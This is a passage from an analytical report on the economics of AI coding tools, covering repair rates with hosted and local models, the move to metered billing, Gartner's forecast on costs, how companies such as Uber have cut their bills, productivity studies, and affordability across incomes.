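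Other signs suggest that the GLM period took more of the developer's time than the repair count implies. On days with commits, the time from the first commit to the last was typically 6.6 hours with Claude and 12.4 with GLM. Over all the active days, that adds up to roughly 100 more hours with GLM. At $60 an hour, those hours would cost almost exactly as much as the saving. Agents often ran unattended, so the developer was not working for much of this time, but if even half of it was work, it would cancel about half the saving. The longest unbroken series of repairs also grew, from 18 commits with Claude to 58 with GLM.

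The repair counts are uncertain. Someone correcting a spelling mistake in a comment may write "fix" in the commit message, and a programmer who commits more often will record more repairs for the same number of bugs. Many of the repairs in the Claude period were to the testing system and had little to do with the model's code. Leaving out all repairs to tests reduces the shares to 27% with Claude and 67% with GLM, which widens the gap.

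The study also cannot show why GLM needed more repairs. The agent program changed along with the model, and GLM ran at 4 bits with no full-precision version for comparison. The developer knew what the study was about and used the two set-ups one after the other, on different tasks. GLM came second, so practice with the codebase should have helped it, and its share of repairs showed no clear decline over the four weeks. Still, one developer and one switch are too few to estimate how large the difference would be elsewhere.

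Peng and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the company sent only some of the work to Claude. They pooled the 613 commits from both periods, sorted them by the size of the change, and applied each model's measured repair rate to each size.

| Changes sent to Claude | Total cost | Saving | Repairs as a share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $11,419 | n/a | 49.1% |
| Large and medium | $9,890 | 13.4% | 57.9% |
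| Large only | $8,412 | 26.3% | 64.6% |
| None | $7,388 | 35.3% | 73.4% |

Giving GLM more of the work saves money but adds repairs, so no mixture has both the lowest cost and the fewest repairs. The simulation is rough. A real router would have to estimate the size of a change before anyone had made it. Of the 613 commits, 275 are repairs from the GLM period, and many of those would not have been needed if Claude had done the original work. The simulation also spreads each model's bill over all 613 commits, although the developer made only 246 with Claude. The totals use mid-2026 prices, so most of the savings would disappear with Opus 5.5.

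### Small models on a laptop

GLM-5.2 is far too large for a personal machine. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) describes four months of trying to do useful coding work with much smaller models, partly on a 32 GB M1 Pro MacBook that also had to run his browser and editor. He compared Claude Opus 5.5 working alone with a setup where Opus described the job, a local model wrote the code, and Opus checked it. The costs in the table cover only the Opus tokens, at list price, and treat the local model as free.

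| Tasks | Who wrote the code | Successful sessions | Opus cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Opus 5.5 | 15 of 15 | $0.14 |
| First set | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, one job at a time | 12 of 15 | $0.21 |
| First set | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, sometimes in several parts | 14 of 15 | $0.20 |
| Second set | Opus 5.5 | 45 of 45 | $0.15 |
| Second set | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 12 of 45 | $1.31 |
| Second set | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 0 of 45 | n/a |

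Using the free model raised the Opus bill every time, because Opus used more tokens explaining the job and checking the answer than it would have used writing the code. The tasks were small and cost only about 14 cents each with Opus, so there was little to save. *Delegent*, which had small models do the searching and testing while the frontier model wrote the code, cut costs most on long tasks.

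The second set makes the local models look worse than they were. Jain's software rejected any code that changed the name of a function's parameter, even when the change did not affect how the code worked. He later tested 36 answers that had been rejected only because a model had dropped an underscore from a name. Of these, 19 worked and 17 did not, even though the jobs were simple and self-contained.

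Waiting was a bigger problem on the laptop. In his own sessions with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Jain typically waited 2.8 seconds for a response to begin when the conversation was in the cache and 69 seconds when it wasn't. A local server that can cache only one conversation can easily lose it when the agent sends a small separate request, such as one to title the session. Ten 69-second waits a day add up to nearly four hours a month. If the programmer does nothing else while waiting, that time costs about $240 at $60 an hour, more than an Ultra subscription.

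Raschka's experience was better. Even with about 50,000 words of context, his Mac Mini generated about 40 tokens per second with small sparse models, and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, generated 30. Of the two agent programs he used, Claude Code needed about twice as many tokens as Codex with the same local models, mainly because it sent more of the earlier conversation again. Providers with caching charge little for this repetition, but it can cause noticeable delays on a slow computer.

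### Costs that buyers leave out

Setting up a local model can take from a few minutes to several weeks. Raschka got his running with a handful of commands in Ollama. Jain tried several serving programs and agents, and ran into faults that are hard for a beginner to recognise. On one cloud machine, a missing compiler made the software fall back to other code without warning. In another case, the program between the agent and the model overwrote pieces of each tool call instead of joining them, so anyone who didn't find the cause would have thought the model was incompetent.

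Even a little labour can outweigh the saving from owning a card. Suppose the programmer in the first example spends ten hours on set-up and one hour a month on updates and repairs, at $60 an hour. Compared with the fast Qwen host, the card now takes almost 16 years to pay for itself instead of 5.6. Compared with the cheaper host, it never does, because each month's upkeep costs twice as much as the hosted model. Someone who enjoys this work, as Raschka does, may reasonably leave it out of the calculation.

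Checking the security of an agent also takes time. Raschka had another AI agent audit the code of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, before he installed it. He turned off automatic updates, so he has to install security fixes himself. He also runs agents on a separate computer because they can read files and run commands. Anyone without a spare computer would have to buy one to do the same.

A local model can generate text as fast as a hosted one. Thirteen of the 23 companies that host Qwen3.8-27B were generating fewer than 50 tokens per second when OpenRouter measured them, so an RTX 5090 would have kept up with more than half of them. Laptops and small desktop computers are more likely to be slower than a host, especially with a dense model.

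### Reasons to run a model locally whatever the price

Some companies can't send their code to an outside provider, or need a lengthy legal review before they do, so the cheaper hosted options may not be available to them. Running the model on their own network keeps the code inside the company. But Peng and colleagues point out that code from different departments then shares the same GPUs and logs, so the company still has to keep each department's code separate.

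A coding tool can send data off the machine even when the model runs locally. Raschka's audit found that Qwen Code could do this by default, sending Alibaba usage data that included session identifiers and details of the tools it used. Users can turn this off with a few lines in a settings file. Claude Code and Codex collect similar data, and Claude Code is harder to check because its source code is not public.

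A local model also works without a good connection, such as on a plane, and it stays the same until its owner replaces it. That helps a team whose prompts and scripts depend on how a particular model responds, because an upgrade that improves most answers can still break the team's workflow. Raschka adds that providers may become more restrictive over time, and thinks it is worth being comfortable with an open model as a backup.

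Usage limits are a more everyday problem. During Jain's second set of tests, his Claude subscription reached its limit and blocked 16 of 90 planned sessions before they started, so he had to run them later. A local model has no quota, and its owner can leave it working all night, paying only for electricity. Its speed still limits how much it can do, though. At ten minutes a session, the RTX 5090 in the example could finish at most 144 sessions a day.

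## Whether AI-assisted programming stays affordable

Affordability depends on how much someone spends on AI relative to the money they have and the value of the work they get for it. A team can pay less per token every year and still run out of money if its usage grows fast enough. A company can also triple its AI bill and still make money on the increase if the extra software earns more than it cost.

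The bill for AI coding is the price per token times the number of tokens used, so it can rise even as the price falls. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Those changes would raise companies' total spending to 2.75 times its earlier level. Some of the growth probably came from companies giving the tools to more people, so the average developer's bill would have risen less than the total.

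### What companies and individuals pay

Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, according to Anthropic's documentation. The cost stays below $30 a day for 90% of users. A July 2025 version of the same page, *Manage costs effectively*, gave figures of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month.

*A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised its figure for average daily spending per developer from $6 to $13 on 15 April 2026. A spokesperson said that the new number reflected real usage data and that neither the price nor the product had changed. Rojas describes $6 as the average "just weeks before", but that figure was already at least nine months old, so the increase was probably gradual. Monthly spending rose more than daily spending, by about 3.6-fold between midpoints. Dividing the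 monthly figures by the daily ones suggests that this was because developers used the tool on more days, with 8 to 10 days a month in the older data and 12 to 19 in the newer.

A few people spend far more than the average. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, business users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or roughly $1,500. As Amplifying notes in its statistics on Claude Code, this compares a high-spending minority with an average, so it is a poor guide to what typical programmers spend.

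Individuals on a subscription can get the same tokens for much less. In May 2026, Simon Willison calculated that his past 30 days of Claude Code and Codex would have cost $2,180 at metered prices, while he had paid $200 for two subscriptions (Willison, 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*).

The best-known case of overspending is Uber. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in an interview for The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months. Uber had encouraged engineers to use the tools as much as possible and ranked them on leaderboards. Willison thinks the story is overblown, because Uber set the budget in 2025 and coding agents became much more useful that November.

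The sums also look smaller next to Uber's other costs. Orosa reports in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* that heavy users each spent $2,000 a month, and that Uber had about 5,000 engineers and spent $3.4 billion on research and development in 2025. If every engineer had been a heavy user all year, the bill would have been $120 million, or 3.5% of research and development spending. Uber had not planned for a bill of this size, but it could afford one.

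### From flat fees to metered use

Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, several large providers stopped charging by the request or the seat and began charging for tokens.

| Date | Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cursor Pro, $20 a month | 500 requests | $20 of tokens at metered prices |
| November 2025 | Claude Enterprise | Seats that covered a typical workday | $20 per seat, plus metered prices |
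| April 2026 | OpenAI Codex | Charges per message | Charges per token |
| June 2026 | GitHub Copilot Pro, $10 a month | A quota of "premium requests" | $10 of tokens at metered prices |

Cursor, an AI code editor, made the change because its hardest requests had come to cost ten times as much as simple ones (Willison, 2025, *Cursor*). Many customers expected the service to stop at their limit and received large bills when it didn't. Cursor apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July.

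GitHub explained that a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost. Shortly before the announcement, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had paused new sign-ups for the Pro, Pro+ and Student plans, according to Neowin's *It's official*. Copilot's monthly fees stayed the same, but how much usage they cover now depends on the model. If Copilot's rates match the providers' list prices, $10 pays for four of the 50-round sessions described earlier if they run on Claude Opus 5.5, or about 125 if they run on GPT-6 Luna. Customers who use up their allowance can no longer switch to a cheaper model for free. Autocomplete remains unmetered on every plan.

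Anthropic and OpenAI still sell subscriptions with usage limits, and Anthropic lets subscribers buy credits once they reach theirs. Those credits can run out faster than a user expects. Anthropic normally keeps a subscriber's cached conversation for an hour, but for only five minutes once the subscriber is using credits, so even a short break can be expensive because the model has to process the conversation again.

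The old flat prices of Cursor and Copilot were clearly too low to cover heavy users. Both companies bought many of their tokens from Anthropic, so list prices were a fair guide to their costs. List prices are not a fair guide to the cost of Anthropic's own subscriptions, because its list price for a typical coding request was about nine times the hardware cost of serving a large open model. At that ratio, Willison's $2,180 of tokens would have cost about $240 to serve, close to the $200 he paid. Lighter users on the same plans would have been profitable.

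Large companies now pay several times as much per token as a hobbyist with a subscription. Metered use brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

### Gartner's salary prediction

In June 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects light users to use the tools more as they come to rely on them, and says developers tend to choose speed and convenience over economy. It also expects providers to raise prices to pay for infrastructure and become profitable. Under metered billing, customers pay more as both usage and prices rise.

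Gartner gave no dollar figures and didn't define "AI coding costs" or say which country's average salary it meant. At $13 every working day, a developer's tokens cost about $3,300 a year. To reach an assumed American salary of $130,000, that cost would have to grow 39-fold, or more than sixfold a year for two years. If Gartner means the end of 2028, the cost would still have to grow more than fourfold a year.

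Spending has grown quickly enough to make this conceivable. Anthropic's monthly average rose about 3.6-fold over at least nine months, or at most 5.5-fold a year. Anthropic also told investors that its net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing business customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But much of that increase could come from customers giving Claude to more employees, which wouldn't raise the cost per developer.

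The heaviest users would need a smaller increase. For someone who already spends $1,500 a month, it would be sevenfold. Agents can also run without anyone watching, so working hours don't limit their use. Anthropic says that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when each agent plans its work first. If a company cut its staff but kept its agents, its cost per remaining developer would also rise.

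The argument about prices is weaker now than when Gartner made its prediction, which followed a spring of price increases. By Willison's calculation, GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as its predecessor, and Opus 4.7 about 1.4 times as much once its new tokenizer is included. OpenAI and Anthropic both later cut prices. Anthropic doesn't seem to need to raise them urgently, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's claim that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If that is right, customers would have to run about two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

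Companies also have little reason to spend that much. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated teams of developers and agents in 432 scenarios to find the cheapest team that could keep up with the work, counting salaries, tokens, and the cost of bugs that reach customers. At realistic development speeds, the cheapest teams spent more on developers than on agents. They spent more on agents only when the project required features at a very high or extreme rate.

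Herbold tested a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that an engineer earning $500,000 should use at least $250,000 of tokens. The simulation does not support any fixed ratio of token spending to salary. It also suggests that a cheap model may not lower the total cost, because teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than teams of humans alone, but teams with weak agents had no consistent advantage. Finding bugs took 61% of the agent budget. These results depend on Herbold's assumptions about bug costs and agents' abilities, and they describe what a well-run company would spend, while real companies can overspend.

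In countries with lower salaries, the prediction could come true much sooner. A programmer who earns $15,000 a year and has the same habits as Anthropic's top 5% would already cost more in tokens than in pay.

### How companies have controlled their bills

Uber, again the best-documented case, now limits each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The cap is more than seven times Anthropic's average, and someone with two tools can spend $3,000 a month, so it mainly stops extreme use.

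Other changes affected ordinary sessions. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that Uber:

- sends smaller tasks to cheaper models automatically;
- stops conversations from growing beyond 400,000 tokens, even if the model could handle a million;
- shows engineers the running cost of each session;
- keeps cached conversations for an hour instead of five minutes.

At Opus 5.5 prices, reusing a million cached tokens costs 20 cents per request and reusing 400,000 costs 8 cents, so limiting context length can by itself make a long session much cheaper.

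Uber says its cost per session fell 52% from a peak in June and its cost per 1,000 requests, using the same model, fell almost 34% from a peak in April. Total spending has been flat since April, and weekly requests have grown 9.4-fold since February. The different starting dates make the improvement look larger than it was. If spending is flat and each request costs one-third less, Uber can make only about 1.5 times as many requests. The move to cheaper models would allow more, but much of the 9.4-fold growth probably came before April, while the bill was still rising. Uber hasn't said how much each measure saved.

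Anthropic gives companies similar advice. It says unexpectedly high bills come mostly from long sessions that nobody cleared and from Opus being left as the default model, and it recommends Sonnet for most coding.

Some companies have turned to open-weight models, and Naga lists experiments with them as one reason for Uber's lower bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, as saying that some open models "are as good without the price tag". Ramp's data suggest that companies turning to open-weight models are still rare.

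Many of the best open models are Chinese. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees had called American companies' use of these models a security risk. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and warned that removing them later would take years. The warning applies more to products with a built-in model than to coding tools, where a programmer can often switch models in the settings. If Congress followed the recommendation, government contractors would lose the saving, but other companies could still use the models.

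### Cost per merged change

Managers often judge whether AI coding tools are worth the money by dividing token spending by the number of pull requests merged. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. By this measure, AI looks worse the more people use it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites one vendor's data in which the heaviest tenth of users merged almost three times as many pull requests as the lightest tenth, at about 300 times the cost per pull request. The lightest users spend almost nothing, so the ratio was bound to be large.

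Agarwal and colleagues tested the link between spending and output more carefully. For five weeks, they followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. A week with twice the token spending had only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spenders at the 90th percentile used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th.

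Some of the difference may be waste, but much of it could be useful work that never appears as a commit. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using agents for analysis, research, planning or other tasks beyond coding in 89% of their evaluations. Judging engineers by cost per merged change would discourage this work and reward splitting one change into several. Spending targets, on the other hand, can encourage unnecessary use. Salesforce set minimum monthly amounts, and a Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token spending for accounting at most and judging the work by its results.

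### Whether the spending pays for itself

Suppose that a developer's output is worth their salary. AI then pays for itself if:

share of extra output > AI spending ÷ salary

For a developer with a salary of $130,000, AI that costs $3,300 a year needs to raise output by only 2.5%, or about an hour of work a week, to pay for itself. At $18,000 a year, the amount Anthropic's heaviest users spend, it needs to raise output by 14%. At the level of spending Gartner predicts, it would have to double the developer's output.

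Estimates of how much AI improves developers' productivity vary. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which 4,867 developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most. In early 2025, however, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI.

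METR (2026) repeated its experiment with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before were now 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new participants were 4% faster. Both results are statistically compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gains are probably larger.

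The largest gains come from a software company that gave its developers unlimited tokens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there, after the chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The company nearly reached that target in the tenth month. The researchers attribute a rise of about 50% to AI, based on comparing each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

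Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more and more reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed or repaired stayed flat, so the weaker review hadn't caused visible harm by April 2026. Older code, where many companies do most of their work, showed almost no gains. Agarwal and colleagues report that the firm's spending rose at least 20-fold while its output doubled, so its AI cost per pull request rose about tenfold.

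If pull requests are a fair measure of value, even a 50% gain would easily justify spending $18,000 a year on AI for a developer paid $130,000, but it would not justify spending $130,000. This is a stronger objection to Gartner's prediction than any forecast of token prices, because a company that spent that much would probably be losing money on the last part of its spending.

The JetBrains result gives a rough idea of when to stop increasing spending. If doubling the spending really adds 10% to output, it is worth about $13,000 a year for a developer on that salary. Going from $3,300 to $6,600 is then worthwhile, but going from $18,000 to $36,000 costs more than it returns. Additional spending can therefore lose money even when the average return is high. The calculation is crude, since busy weeks may increase both commits and token use, and commits miss much of what engineers do with agents.

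### Who can still afford it

Token prices vary much less between countries than incomes do. The table compares monthly costs with two assumed pre-tax salaries. The first three rows are for the programmer described earlier, who runs 200 agent sessions a month.

| What the programmer uses | Monthly cost | Share of a $130,000 salary | Share of a $15,000 salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, metered | $16 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
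| Qwen3.8-27B from a cheaper host | $31 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Max subscription, if its limits allow | $100 | 0.9% | 8% |
| Average Claude Code use at a company | about $200 | 1.8% | 16% |
| Claude Code, top 5% of business users | about $1,500 | 14% | 120% |

Large firms pay the highest prices per token but have the least trouble affording them. They can set caps, choose models automatically and share the cost of servers among many developers. But they struggle to tell whether the money is well spent. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was hard to connect AI use with useful new features, and IET reports that he expects the company to start weighing token costs against headcount.

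Freelancers can use subscriptions, which remain the cheapest way to get a lot of work from a frontier model. For someone earning $60 an hour, a $200 plan costs less than three and a half hours' pay. A freelancer paid by the project keeps the gain from working faster, but one paid by the hour may earn less. Freelancers also risk a provider lowering its limits, as Cursor in effect did. Willison points out that most professionals could justify only one $200 plan, which makes them less likely to try a competitor.

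Students have little money, and their work has no market value to offset the cost. But they benefit from Copilot's free autocomplete and rarely need 200 agent sessions a month. At 8 cents a session, $5 of GPT-6 Luna would cover about 60 coding exercises. The pause in sign-ups for Copilot's Student plan shows the risk of relying on one company's free offer.

Open-source maintainers often do valuable work unpaid, so an AI tool can be well worth its price to the world and still be too expensive for them. They clearly want such tools, since METR found that a growing share of open-source developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even when it paid them $50 an hour. Maintainers may also have to review AI-written code from strangers. If their load grows as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, they will spend more unpaid hours reviewing code that other people produced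 cheaply.

Ordinary professional use of a frontier model can cost a programmer in a low-wage country a sixth of their salary. Blockport's *Anthropic IPO positions Claude for enterprise customers* cites an estimate by the researcher Suvrankar Datta that only about 100 million people can afford a paid Claude plan, but doesn't explain how he arrived at it. Account bans are another obstacle. 华尔街见闻 describes Claude as notorious for them among users in mainland China, so open-weight models matter there whatever they cost.

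Free tiers give all these groups some access, but providers can withdraw it. Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense, which suggests the free tier will last only as long as it attracts paying customers.

Small open models are a more dependable source of affordable help. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, and many companies compete to host Qwen3.8-27B. A model for autocomplete runs on an ordinary laptop, and one that can handle routine agent work costs $31 a month to rent at the rates above, even with heavy use. The help available at these prices should improve as small models do. A programmer who can afford only $31 will still be at a disadvantage to one whose employer pays $1,500, especially on long, difficult tasks.
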